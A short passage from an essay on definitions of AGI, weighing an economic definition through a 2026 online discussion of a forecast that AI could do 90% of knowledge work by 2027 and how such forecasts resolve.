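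A third definition is economic. A 2026 discussion on Astral Codex Ten was about a forecast of a 25% chance that an AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" would exist by 2027. One commenter described a workplace where most people who mentioned AI thought it just made things up. The commenter had used Claude on a personal laptop to look at some public data and saved about half an hour. Another wrote that "there is a difference between _can do_ and _does do_". The definition covers only what AI can do, so slow adoption doesn't count against the forecast, but adoption is also the easiest way to find out whether AI can do a job. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, the forecast resolves in less than four weeks. If it means by the end of the year, the forecast has as much time left as Legg's.

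Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would solve famous open problems by the end of 2026 was right, but a forecast of AGI by then was wrong by Legg's and Hassabis's standards, though the forecaster could still defend it under the economic standard.
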